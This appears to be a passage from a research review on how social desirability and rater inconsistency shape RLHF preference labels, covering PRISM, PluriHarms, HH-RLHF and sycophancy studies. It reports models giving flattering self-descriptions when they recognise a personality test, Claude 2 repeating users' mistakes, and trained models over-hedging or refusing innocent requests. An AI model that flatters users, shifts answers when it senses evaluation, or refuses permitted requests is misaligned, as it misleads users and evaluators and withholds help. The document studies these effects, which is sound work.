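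PRISM can't show whether people overstate respectable wishes to look good, because the same researchers received both the wishes and the scores, and nobody varied whether participants felt watched. A new study could randomly assign participants to give both in private or under review. If people do overstate these wishes, the private group should state them less strongly, and its wishes should be closer to its scores.

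### How models answer questions about themselves

Language models also give flattering answers about themselves. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), Salecha, Ireland and colleagues gave a standard 100-item personality questionnaire to models that are now long out of date. The questionnaire measures the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset). Most people consider high scores desirable on all of them except neuroticism.

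The researchers varied how many questions a model received at once, starting a new session for each batch. When GPT-4 got twenty questions at once instead of one, its average scores on the four desirable traits rose by 0.73 to 0.96 points on a five-point scale, and its neuroticism fell by 0.85. The average shift was 1.2 times the standard deviation among people, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 88th.

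Salecha and colleagues attribute the shift to models recognizing that they are being tested. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 correctly identified a personality survey from five random questions more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that a single question came from a personality survey had about the same effect as giving it five questions, which suggests that the shift doesn't come only from a model keeping its answers consistent when it answers twenty questions together. Rewording every item in the negative reduced the shift by more than half, so part of it depended on wording.

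Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested nine newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played 50 invented people with known personalities, once told to answer honestly and once told to make a really good impression. When the models rated 60 statements one at a time, the instruction to make a good impression shifted all five traits in the desirable direction for every model, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant.

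The researchers then put the same statements into 30 pairs, matched so that both statements sounded about equally good, and asked which one described the person better. Only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant. The paired format recovered the invented personalities somewhat less accurately, but it also collected half as many answers. Because the models had been told to fake, the experiment measures how easily they can do so and provides little evidence of how often they do it unprompted.

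A preference label is already a choice between two options, but choosing one may make the rater look much better than choosing the other. A developer could apply the same matching to raters by using only pairs in which both choices would look equally respectable. However, this would exclude many of the pairs that put a frank answer against a flattering one, and developers need those pairs to reduce sycophancy.

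Chupilkin ran list experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5. He asked each model a hundred times how many of four scientific statements it agreed with, then another hundred times with a fifth statement added. Adding "Mass surveillance can sometimes be justified" raised the count for all three. Claude never agreed with this statement when asked directly, but Gemini and GPT-5 did, so their approval was hardly hidden. Claude's and Gemini's counts also rose for statements about torture, discrimination and a first nuclear strike, though both models rejected these statements when asked for a yes or no.

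As a check, Chupilkin added "The Sun rises in the West", which left the counts unchanged. This shows that models don't report a higher number whenever the list is longer. But a model that counts loosely might exclude an obviously false statement and still include a debatable one. A better check would be to add a debatable statement on a harmless subject that the model rejects when asked directly.

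### Models that label text for researchers

Developers and researchers increasingly use models to label text, so a tendency toward respectable answers could affect the labels. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small open models label tweets for hate speech, offensive language and opinions on abortion, and compared their labels with existing ones.

| Model | Offensive tweets missed | Inoffensive tweets flagged | Hateful tweets missed | Other tweets flagged as hateful | Tweets labelled as opposing abortion (reference: 67.5%) |
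|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 72.9% | 3.1% | 31.6% | 23.9% | 27.9% |
| Mistral | 31.2% | 16.5% | 5.1% | 60.4% | 43.9% |
| Qwen | 26.3% | 18.1% | 6.5% | 53.3% | 43.9% |

Zephyr labelled exactly the right share of tweets as hateful, 43.0%, but only because its false positives and false negatives cancelled out. A researcher who checked only the total would have missed this. Asking the models to be safe and fair didn't reliably help. With that instruction, Mistral found 37.1% of the tweets opposing abortion, even fewer than without it.

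Kotte calls all of these errors social desirability bias, arguing that models overlook offensive tweets because they are reluctant to use an unpleasant label and flag harmless ones because they are trying not to seem permissive. This explanation is hard to test because it fits errors in both directions. Confusion about what the original labellers counted as offensive would produce the same pattern. The shift toward neutral labels on abortion is better evidence because all three models moved in the same direction.

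Models that stand in for survey respondents also lean toward socially acceptable answers. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (Chapala, Mironov and Deng, 2025) had three models answer as 5,441 Americans and compared their answers with those from a real election survey. On sensitive questions, the models chose the socially acceptable option more often than people did. On every question where the researchers could identify a desirable answer, it was also the more left-leaning one, so a political tilt might also explain the result. If the real respondents had also adjusted their answers to seem more acceptable, the comparison would understate the models' bias.

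Asking what "this respondent" would think, instead of what "you" think, reliably narrowed the gap for two of the three models. Survey researchers use the same technique with people, who find it easier to attribute an embarrassing opinion to someone else. A developer could likewise ask raters which answer most users would prefer, although raters may guess wrong.

### Whether raters are the cause

In *PACIFIC* (2026), models that inferred users' personalities from their stated preferences always recognized a high score on a trait but recognized a low one at most 40% of the time. The paper attributes this bias to RLHF, which trains models on preference labels. Models could also have learned it from ordinary writing, in which people seldom describe themselves as closed-minded or disagreeable.

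Johannes Eichstaedt and Aadesh Salecha, who worked on the 2024 personality study, were more cautious. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), Eichstaedt said he suspected that both the original training text and RLHF contributed to the bias, and Salecha said it was hard to attribute to any one phase. The study's results don't suggest a simple link with preference training. When asked ten questions at once, Llama 3 shifted by 0.98 human standard deviations and Llama 2 by only 0.18, though Meta had trained both on human preferences.

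The most direct test would be to give the same questionnaire to one model after each stage of its training. Suppose that asking twenty questions instead of one shifts the model's answers by 0.2 standard deviations after training on ordinary text, 0.5 after training on written examples of good answers, and 0.9 after preference training. Preference training would then account for 0.4 of the 0.9 standard deviations.

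That still wouldn't show that raters wanted to look good. They may sincerely like a cheerful, conscientious assistant, or the developer's guidelines may ask for one. To separate these explanations, a developer could train two copies of the same model, one on labels from raters who believed their choices were private and the other on labels from raters who expected a review. If the first copy shifted by 0.8 and the second by 0.9, expecting a review would explain only the 0.1 difference.

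None of the studies of models described here makes either comparison. Kotte's three models differ in both their original and later training, Chapala and colleagues tested only already-tuned models, and Okada and colleagues left the link with training to future work. Kotte cites Tjuatja and colleagues (2024), who found that models trained with RLHF often depart from human patterns of bias in surveys, but this finding doesn't isolate the wish to look good. A comparison across training stages may exist elsewhere, and anyone with access to a model's intermediate versions could run one with little effort. Comparing private with observed raters would require new labels, because existing preference datasets don't record whether raters thought they were being watched.

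## The same rater asked twice: the PRISM and PluriHarms audit

Some datasets happen to include two scores from the same rater for the same item, or for two very similar items. If the scores are far apart, at least one of them poorly reflects what the rater thinks. In a 2026 ICML paper, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such cases in PRISM, whose participants also said what they wanted from a chatbot, and in a newer dataset called PluriHarms. They argue that many of the ratings used in RLHF may not reflect a genuine preference, and that developers should check whether raters have an opinion before deciding how to combine their opinions.

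### Who scored what

PRISM participants wrote their own opening messages and saw answers from up to four models side by side. They scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded a number from 1 to 100 without showing it. The highest-scoring model continued the conversation, giving two answers to each later message, and the participant scored both. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, the whole task took 70 minutes on average.

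For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) paid 100 people in the United States $15 an hour to score 150 prompts for harm. The raters imagined that a chatbot had given a helpful and accurate reply, then scored the prompt from 0 (a question about the weather) to 100 (a request for help with child trafficking). A language model had written the prompts in sets of eleven, each covering one subject and ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. The researchers kept at most two prompts from each set and favoured borderline cases.

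The PluriHarms scores are therefore judgements of requests, so they are less direct evidence about preference labels than the PRISM scores. Neither project was designed to ask people the same thing twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues had to search for accidental repeats.

### Four explanations for an unstable answer

The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues barely matched. He concluded that many of them had no opinion, and called their answers *non-attitudes*. People may give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Offering "I don't know" as an option changes the distribution of survey answers considerably.

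The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often form a preference only when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. He and Sarah Lichtenstein published experiments in 1971 in which people chose one gamble over another but offered a higher price for the one they had rejected. Such a *constructed preference* is real at the time, but a change in wording or context can produce a different one.

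Ghafouri and colleagues add two more categories. A *measurement artifact* comes from misreading the answer or misunderstanding the task. A *genuine preference* reflects what the rater values, although it may not be fully settled. They applied these categories by hand to 44 cases in which a PRISM rater had scored the same answer from the same model twice, with the two scores at least 15 points apart.

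| Category | Example of one rater's scores for one answer | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | An ordinary reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret the score cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | A reply that merely repeated the user's message: 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
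| Genuine but unsettled preference | A reply agreeing with the user's view of people who lead insurrections: 63 and 85 | 1 | Use it for training |

The researchers sorted each case by its content, asking whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about such an exchange. They put all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar small talk under non-attitudes, and none of the 18 cases that involved opinions, values or creative tasks. This pattern follows largely from the sorting method. If a rater had clicked carelessly on the Kanye West answer, the case would still have been classified as a constructed preference, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't observe what raters were thinking.

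The categories may also matter less for training than for understanding raters. Random answers from people with no opinion average out, but a shared wording or screen design may push many constructed preferences in the same direction. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a developer can reasonably train on, but they object to treating her answers and a non-attitude as the same kind of noise.

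### How many of the pairs were repeats

The researchers used an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, to find pairs of similar prompts that the same rater had scored. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by 15 points or more, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

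Many of these pairs were not repeats, however. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 PRISM pairs, but the answers were also identical in only 65. In the other 70, the rater had scored two different answers to the same message, which is the kind of difference a preference dataset is meant to record. Ghafouri and colleagues then dropped 21 of those 65 pairs because different models had written the same text, which left the 44. Raters didn't know which model had written an answer, so the 21 pairs were as good a test as the 44.

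The audit doesn't report how many identical answers received similar scores. Without that number, nobody can calculate how often PRISM raters contradict themselves on a true repeat. The audit therefore can't provide the measure of stability needed for contracts based on repeated items.

The paper also reports that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their similar pairs. This figure seems to come from a much larger pool, in which 54.9% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent. PRISM's files repeat the prompt beside each rival answer, and the dataset's totals imply at least 42,000 pairs of rival answers to opening messages. Most pairs in the larger pool are therefore probably one rater's scores for different models' answers to the same prompt. If so, the 54.9% rate mainly shows that raters liked some answers better than others.

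The 15-point threshold is roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's scores between similar items. To be counted as consistent, a PRISM participant had to score similar items within 15 points of each other on a slider without numbers. If only differences of at least twice the rater's own standard deviation count as inconsistent, the share of inconsistent pairs falls from 54% to 21% in a broad PRISM pool and from 37% to 15% in a similar PluriHarms pool.

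Unstable scores can still produce a stable choice. Suppose a rater's typical scores for two answers are 80 and 60, and each score varies independently with a standard deviation of 15. She will put them in the wrong order about 17% of the time, or about 41% if her typical scores are 65 and 60. The audit doesn't measure how often the order changes, which a developer who turns scores into preference labels would want to know.

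### The 44 identical answers

Ghafouri and colleagues describe the 44 cases as ratings of the same answer on different occasions, but in some cases the two copies may have appeared side by side on the screen. For each message after the first, PRISM's software requested two answers from the chosen model. When a user writes only "thank you", a model can easily produce the same reply twice. A participant who sees two identical replies might rate one of them 100 and not move the other slider.

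PRISM's scores cluster at exactly 50, which the dataset's creators attribute to people not moving the slider. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues publish include a score of 50. In one, a polite reply to a user's thanks received 100 and 50. PRISM records the conversation and turn for every score, so anyone can check how many of the 44 pairs came from a single screen.

The three "Hello" scores can't all have come from one screen, because the same model never gave more than two answers at once. But separate conversations usually took place within a single task of little more than an hour, whereas Converse's respondents had months to forget their earlier answers. The three scores form three pairs, each more than 15 points apart, so this one rater may account for three of the 44 cases.

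An opening score also depends on the other responses, since the same greeting could look good beside a clumsy one but dull beside a witty one. The scores decided which model would continue, so participants could steer in a small way by giving a low score, such as 10, to a model they didn't want. PRISM warns that some people may have picked a bad model on purpose because an offensive one was more fun to talk to, or because they wanted to get around its safeguards.

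The scores for replies that merely repeated the user's message are clearer evidence of bad ratings. One such reply received 91 and 50, and the 91 is hard to justify.

### Similar prompts with different wording

The 673 PluriHarms comparisons came from only seven pairs of prompts, each scored by about 100 people. One researcher judged that three pairs were the same request in different words, and that in the other four pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other. The prompts within those four pairs differed, for example, in the age of a child at risk or how graphic a description the user wanted.

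The headline count of inconsistent ratings includes cases where the rater scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researcher expected. Based on the published percentages, these make up about 106 of the 240 cases. In another 31, the rater scored the supposedly worse prompt more than 15 points lower. One person gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version.

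The three pairs with equivalent meanings are a better test.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm scores | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

One rater gave the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0. Some others probably also read the two prompts differently, since the second scored 15 points lower on average. The second prompt states a goal that could sound legitimate, and a rater who takes this as a sign of the user's intentions may score the two differently while having a stable opinion about both. Asking a separate group whether the two requests were equivalent would help settle this.

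For the app prompts, individual raters' scores changed a lot in both directions, but the averages were only about a point apart. More raters would average out this kind of instability, but not the reactor result, because there the wording shifted the scores of the group as a whole. A model trained on such scores could learn to treat a dangerous request as safer when the user words it in a certain way.

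Ghafouri and colleagues ran their own small survey, in which 15 people scored two pairs of reworded prompts. The average scores within a pair differed by 17.7 points, but only about 13% of participants changed a score by 15 points or more. These figures are hard to reconcile, and the sample is too small to add much evidence.

### Are less consistent raters more lenient?

The audit's most important claim for training is that inconsistency biases the results. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of PluriHarms raters gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Across raters, inconsistency correlated with average harm score at −0.65.

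This part of the audit doesn't use repeated or reworded prompts. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of her scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of equally many of her scores picked at random}}$$

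A ratio near 1 means her scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But PluriHarms deliberately includes mild and severe prompts on similar subjects. A rater who distinguishes carefully between them will get a higher ratio than one who gives every prompt about children the same score.

The upper limit of the scale can also make strict raters look more consistent. Suppose one rater scores five prompts about weapons 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and five about office life 0, 0, 10, 10 and 20. A second rater is 30 points stricter but otherwise agrees with her. Because the scale stops at 100, he gives the weapons prompts 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100, and the office prompts 30, 30, 40, 40 and 50. Each would repeat their own scores exactly if asked again, but for weapons her inconsistency ratio is 0.21 and his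 is 0.09.

Saving effort is another possible explanation. If some PluriHarms raters gave nearly everything a high score, as some respondents did in Krosnick and Alwin's survey, they would appear both strict and consistent. The correlation is real, but it doesn't show that lenient raters have weaker opinions or that strict raters are more accurate.

### What removing the inconsistent raters changed

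According to the paper, removing inconsistent raters shifts the average harm score by 13.2 points and reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Its details suggest the effects are smaller. The 13.2 points are the difference between the average scores of two halves of the group, so dropping one half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points.

To get verdicts, the researchers simulated panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Panels from the more consistent half of raters reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and panels from the less consistent half reversed it on 11 (7%). These add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the reported figure seems to combine the effects of two opposite filters.

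Some reversals would happen whichever raters a developer removed, because PluriHarms contains many borderline prompts and small panels often disagree about those. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report the natural comparison, which is removing half of the raters at random. Even 11% would matter to a developer who relies on five raters per prompt, as long as it is clearly more than random removal would produce.

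### Inattention and personal traits

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against carelessness, a simpler explanation than missing or constructed opinions, by noting that inconsistency persists among people who passed attention checks and did well on unambiguous prompts. Li and colleagues had placed three checks among the prompts, each asking for a score within a certain range, and excluded eight people who failed at least one. The remaining raters gave clearly harmful prompts an average score of 92 and clearly harmless ones 6.6.

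Three checks can catch someone who reads almost nothing, but they can easily miss someone whose attention occasionally slips. A person who skips one prompt in ten at random has at least a 73% chance of passing all three (0.9³). That person would also miss at least one prompt in 19% of pairs, which is more than the 16.7% of equivalent pairs with scores over 30 points apart. Not every lapse would produce a gap that large, but occasional inattention could explain a good part of the result.

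The differences between subjects favour the researchers' reply. If lapses were random, the Goldman Sachs prompts should have produced about as many large gaps as the other two pairs, but they produced only 5%, against more than 22%. But raters may have needed only a glance to recognize the Goldman Sachs questions as harmless, so skimming could also have caused more errors on the longer, more technical prompts. Recording how long people spent on each prompt would help separate the two explanations.

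Ghafouri and colleagues also found that age, education, politics, experience of online abuse and psychological measures explained almost none of the raters' inconsistency. Li and colleagues found that such traits do slightly predict how harmful people think a prompt is, explaining 2.3% of the variation in scores.

This is good evidence against screening raters by background, but weaker evidence about motives, because the analysis didn't include how much raters needed the money, whether they feared rejection, or how much they wanted to look good. The inconsistency ratio may also be a poor measure of individual raters. In the PluriHarms model, differences between themes account for about half of the variation in the ratio, and stable differences between raters account for only 11%, so no rater trait could predict much of it.

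### Steady answers given for an audience

A rater who always tries to please the reviewer or always rewards flattery will pass every consistency check, which is also a problem with paying raters for consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will similarly look reliable, even if the developer meant something else. Repeating a question can reveal a steady motive only if the conditions change, for instance if the rater gives one of the answers privately.

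Filtering for consistency could even give such raters more influence. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 raters always choose the flattering answer, and 45% of the other 80 prefer it, so it gets 56% of the labels. Suppose the developer removes the less consistent half of the group, and all 50 of the people removed are careful raters. The flattering answer's share then rises to

$$\frac{20 + 0.45 \times 30}{50} = 67\%$$

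Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model, and they say it is unknown whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would improve one. There is some evidence that PRISM is useful without such a filter. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to compare models without knowing which was which. Participants preferred models trained on the PRISM ratings to the general-purpose model they were built from. Training on everyone's pooled ratings worked almost as well as adapting the model to each person's own.

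The ratings must therefore contain information about what people like, even if many individual scores are unreliable. But the models trained on them also became wordier and more sycophantic, and did more to form a relationship with the user. Kirk and colleagues found that people reward these traits in short tests, although the traits may be harmful over a longer period.

Repeating some items deliberately would be a cheap way to measure how stable preference labels are. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. At 50 cents a rating, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings would cost $250. They also recommend an "unsure" option with no penalty for using it, so that people without an opinion don't have to invent one. Contractors may still avoid it if they think a reviewer will see it as laziness.

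A developer could test whether filtering helps by training three reward models: one on all the labels, one without the least consistent raters, and one without an equal number of raters chosen at random. The test should use new choices from people the filter did not select, because a model trained on consistent raters will predict other consistent raters better.

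## Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset and what its raters rewarded

PRISM's participants said what they wanted from a chatbot and sometimes scored the same answer twice. An older dataset, which Anthropic released in 2022 and researchers usually call HH-RLHF, offers neither check. But Anthropic described in detail how it found, paid and instructed the raters, and outsiders have since audited the labels several times. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of models trained on the dataset at more than 200. The documentation, audits and wide use make it unusually easy to trace one set of labels from hiring to model behaviour.

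### Hiring, pay and instructions

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers hold written conversations with a chatbot. After each message, workers chose between two possible replies, and the conversation continued from the one they chose. In the helpfulness task, they asked for advice or for help with writing and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the other task, *red-teaming*, they tried to provoke the chatbot into saying something harmful and chose the more harmful reply. The helpfulness task produced about 118,000 comparisons, and red-teaming produced about 44,000.

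The first raters were US workers on Mechanical Turk who had a qualification given for a good record there. Roughly 20 of them produced about 80% of the data, so the researchers reviewed only those 20, mainly by checking how varied and sophisticated their conversations were. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well would also be good at judging responses. Later they kept a regular group of about 30, half from Mechanical Turk and half from Upwork.

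If the 20 prolific workers contributed equally, each supplied 4% of the labels. Three of them, with 12% of the labels, could then have reversed the order in the flattery example, where just over 9% of raters were enough.

Anthropic paid Upwork workers by the hour and Mechanical Turk workers by the task, and aimed to pay everyone well above California's minimum wage. Bai and colleagues observe that paying by the task encouraged quicker conversations. Mechanical Turk workers made up half of the regular group but produced 80 to 85% of its weekly comparisons, partly because they also took on more work. The researchers found it easier to get very good conversations from hourly workers. This fits the theory of payment rules, but workers choose their own platform, and the researchers judged the workers' writing, not their labels. The public files contain only the chosen and rejected versions of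 each conversation, so outsiders can't compare the two groups' choices.

Anthropic mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, but its instructions stated that lying isn't helpful, and a page of advanced instructions warned that the chatbot often invented websites. If both replies had serious problems, Anthropic asked workers to record only a weak preference, to avoid "teaching the AI any sort of bad behavior". So these workers, unlike the control group in the ultimatum games, had reason to believe their choices would train an AI.

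Even so, the raters often preferred replies with broken web links. Saving effort explains this better than lack of knowledge does, because anyone can click on a link and most of the raters were paid by the task, which gave them a reason to save effort. But some may never have opened the advanced instructions, and others may have noticed the broken link and still found the rest of the reply more useful. Bai and colleagues had not expected much fact-checking.

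### What 63% agreement means

The researchers also labelled about 320 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with the workers about 63% of the time. Either inattention or differing preferences could produce that figure. If the researchers were always right, and the workers matched them when paying attention and guessed otherwise, the workers would have paid attention to only 26% of the pairs. If everyone was careful but each pair split people 75 to 25, two people would also agree about 63% of the time.

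Anthropic's largest reward model, trained on the workers' labels, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers themselves did. This suggests that at least some of the disagreement was random, because training averages out random errors. It doesn't rule out a bias that most workers shared. With only 320 comparisons, the true rate of agreement could also be anywhere from about 58% to 68%, and Bai and colleagues suspect that the sample was unrepresentative.

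Anthropic did not select or drop workers based on how often they agreed with others. It tried having workers review one another's conversations, but those who raised difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores because the better reply was harder to identify. A bonus for agreement would therefore have rewarded workers for asking the chatbot easy questions.

### Raters who passed a test

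OpenAI took the opposite approach for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own. The researchers also graded applicants' written replies to delicate requests and asked applicants which groups' sensitivities they felt able to recognize. As a guideline, they looked for 75% agreement with their own judgments and a score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies, but the final choice was subjective.

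| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Regular raters | About 30 | About 40 |
| Basis for selection | Quality of their conversations | Agreement with researchers, writing, sensitivity to offensive text |
| Who wrote the prompts | The rater | Mostly OpenAI's customers, some raters |
| Reported agreement | About 63%, workers with researchers | 72.6%, raters with one another |

An applicant can reach 75% by sharing the researchers' taste, by following the instructions closely, or by guessing what the researchers would choose. A passing score doesn't show which. The three kinds of applicant might label the same way except on pairs that the instructions don't cover, where the first will choose what she likes and the third will try to guess what OpenAI wants. Applicants can also pass by luck. On a test of 40 rankings, someone whose true rate of agreement is 70% would still pass about three times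 in ten.

The cutoff was demanding for a question of taste. In earlier work on summaries, researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so many of them might have failed a similar test written by a colleague.

The screened raters also agreed with one another less often than unscreened raters did. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same companies without testing them, and its members agreed 77.3% of the time. Perhaps people who notice subtle offence find more to disagree about. The second group also preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of the people who trained it.

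Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their raters' preferences depended on the instructions, on who gave them, and on the work being "a paid job". InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions, and they suspect this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility. Someone who saw only the labels might have concluded that the raters were cautious people.

Anthropic's researchers also stopped asking raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because the question required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. In a voluntary, anonymous survey, 17 of the 19 raters who responded said the pay was fair. Resentment over pay is therefore unlikely to have influenced those 17, but more than half the team didn't respond, and the survey came from the people who had hired them.

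### Choosing the less harmful of two replies

In the red-teaming half of HH-RLHF, workers picked the more harmful of two replies, and the other counts as "harmless". Chehbouni and colleagues read 4,200 of these "harmless" replies to see what they were like.

| Type of reply | Share |
|---|---|
| Refused for safety reasons, or explained the danger | 11.8% |
| Failed to answer, for example by repeating the question or writing nonsense | 44.5% |
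| Harmful, but less so than the alternative | 43.7% |

A sincere and careful rater would have produced much the same table. When both replies are harmful, she has to mark one as worse, which makes the other the preferred reply in the dataset. If one reply is racist and the other is gibberish, the gibberish is labeled as preferred. A developer who trains on these labels without looking at them may teach a model to fail, even though no rater wanted that.

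Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models on the dataset and found that training could make a model refuse innocent requests more often when they mentioned some demographic groups than others. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the red-teaming half, where workers were deliberately writing provocations. That role is enough to explain the imbalance, whatever the workers thought of these groups.

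Anthropic soon reduced its reliance on such labels. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes training assistants on human labels for helpfulness and on a model's judgements for harmlessness.

### Predicting which reply wins

The helpfulness half is more informative about raters' tastes. In Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's stated views. They then fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry formula in which the reward gap is a sum over features:

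$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if reply A has more of feature *i*, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if neither does. The weights $\alpha_i$ are those that best fit the raters' choices. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices not used to fit it. A reward model with 52 billion parameters correctly predicted about 72%, so the 23 features captured nearly everything that model could predict.

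Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of which reply raters preferred, though the top predictor depended on details of the analysis. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points with the others held equal.

A six-point difference is large enough to matter. If two replies are otherwise equally good, raters choose the agreeing one 56% of the time instead of 50%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24. The flattery example had the same gap, and the trained model there gave the flattering answer 77% of the time.

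Raters may have chosen replies that agreed with them without liking agreement itself. In HH-RLHF the rater wrote the user's messages herself, which is the situation in which Shapira and colleagues expected shared mistakes to matter most. If she believes that bats are blind and says so, she may choose the reply that agrees because agreement pleases her or because she thinks the reply is correct. She may also have invented the opinion to keep the conversation going, in which case neither explanation applies.

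### From the labels to the model

Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on these labels and partly on AI judgements. They had an earlier Claude model write up to 32 replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. With more candidates, the chosen replies were less likely to adopt a wrong answer the user had suggested or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise arguments that users said they liked.

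So the same reward model increased one form of sycophancy under one method and reduced it under another. Some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must also have contributed. The effect was clearer when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation before the Claude 2 reward model scored it. Selecting replies by these scores consistently produced less sycophancy than selecting them by the original scores.

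In a further experiment, raters judged replies to prompts they had not written. The researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one of them. For each prompt, they produced a persuasive reply that agreed and a helpful one that explained the mistake. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

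None of these crowdworkers had stated the misconception, so the agreeing reply didn't flatter them. Some may have shared the belief, and others may have found the false argument convincing. The agreeing replies were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers had used a reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts. This experiment is the paper's best evidence that raters can prefer agreeing replies without wanting to be agreed with. The Claude 2 reward model made similar errors, choosing the agreeing reply about 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

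### Students label the same conversations

The original labels came from people whose pay depended on finishing tasks or staying on the project. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 students on a graduate computer science course relabel 720 items from the dataset, half from each part. Two students judged each item, once by choosing between the replies, with "no preference" as an option, and once by scoring each reply separately from 1 to 5.

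When two students chose between replies, they gave the same answer 59% of the time and picked opposite replies 19% of the time. Otherwise, only one of them had a preference. Agreement was 54% when the researchers turned the scores into choices. Different items also looked difficult under the two methods, and only about a quarter of the most disputed items were the same.

Students on a course didn't obviously agree with each other much more than Anthropic's workers did, which is some evidence against payment by the task being the main cause of the workers' disagreement. But the figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic allowed no ties. The students also had their own motives, and an assignment can be as tempting to rush as a paid task. Their instructions were deliberately vague about what "quality" meant. The results are therefore better evidence that the question raters are asked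 affects their labels than that pay has no effect.

### Audits that find the features themselves

Sharma and colleagues had to choose their 23 features in advance. Later methods find features in the data. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) uses language models to write and test principles that would explain people's choices. The method in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) found more than one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences.

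The method turns each reply in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one list from the other. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network that breaks a complicated pattern into a few simpler ones, then learns 32 recurring differences, of which about four apply to any given pair. A language model describes each difference in words, based on pairs that show it strongly. Finally, a regression estimates how much each difference changes a reply's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

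Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets. These are some of the results for HH-RLHF.

| What distinguished the reply | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gave direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 points | 24% |
| Expressed uncertainty or deflected instead of answering | −14 points | 23% |
| Went along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points | 9% |

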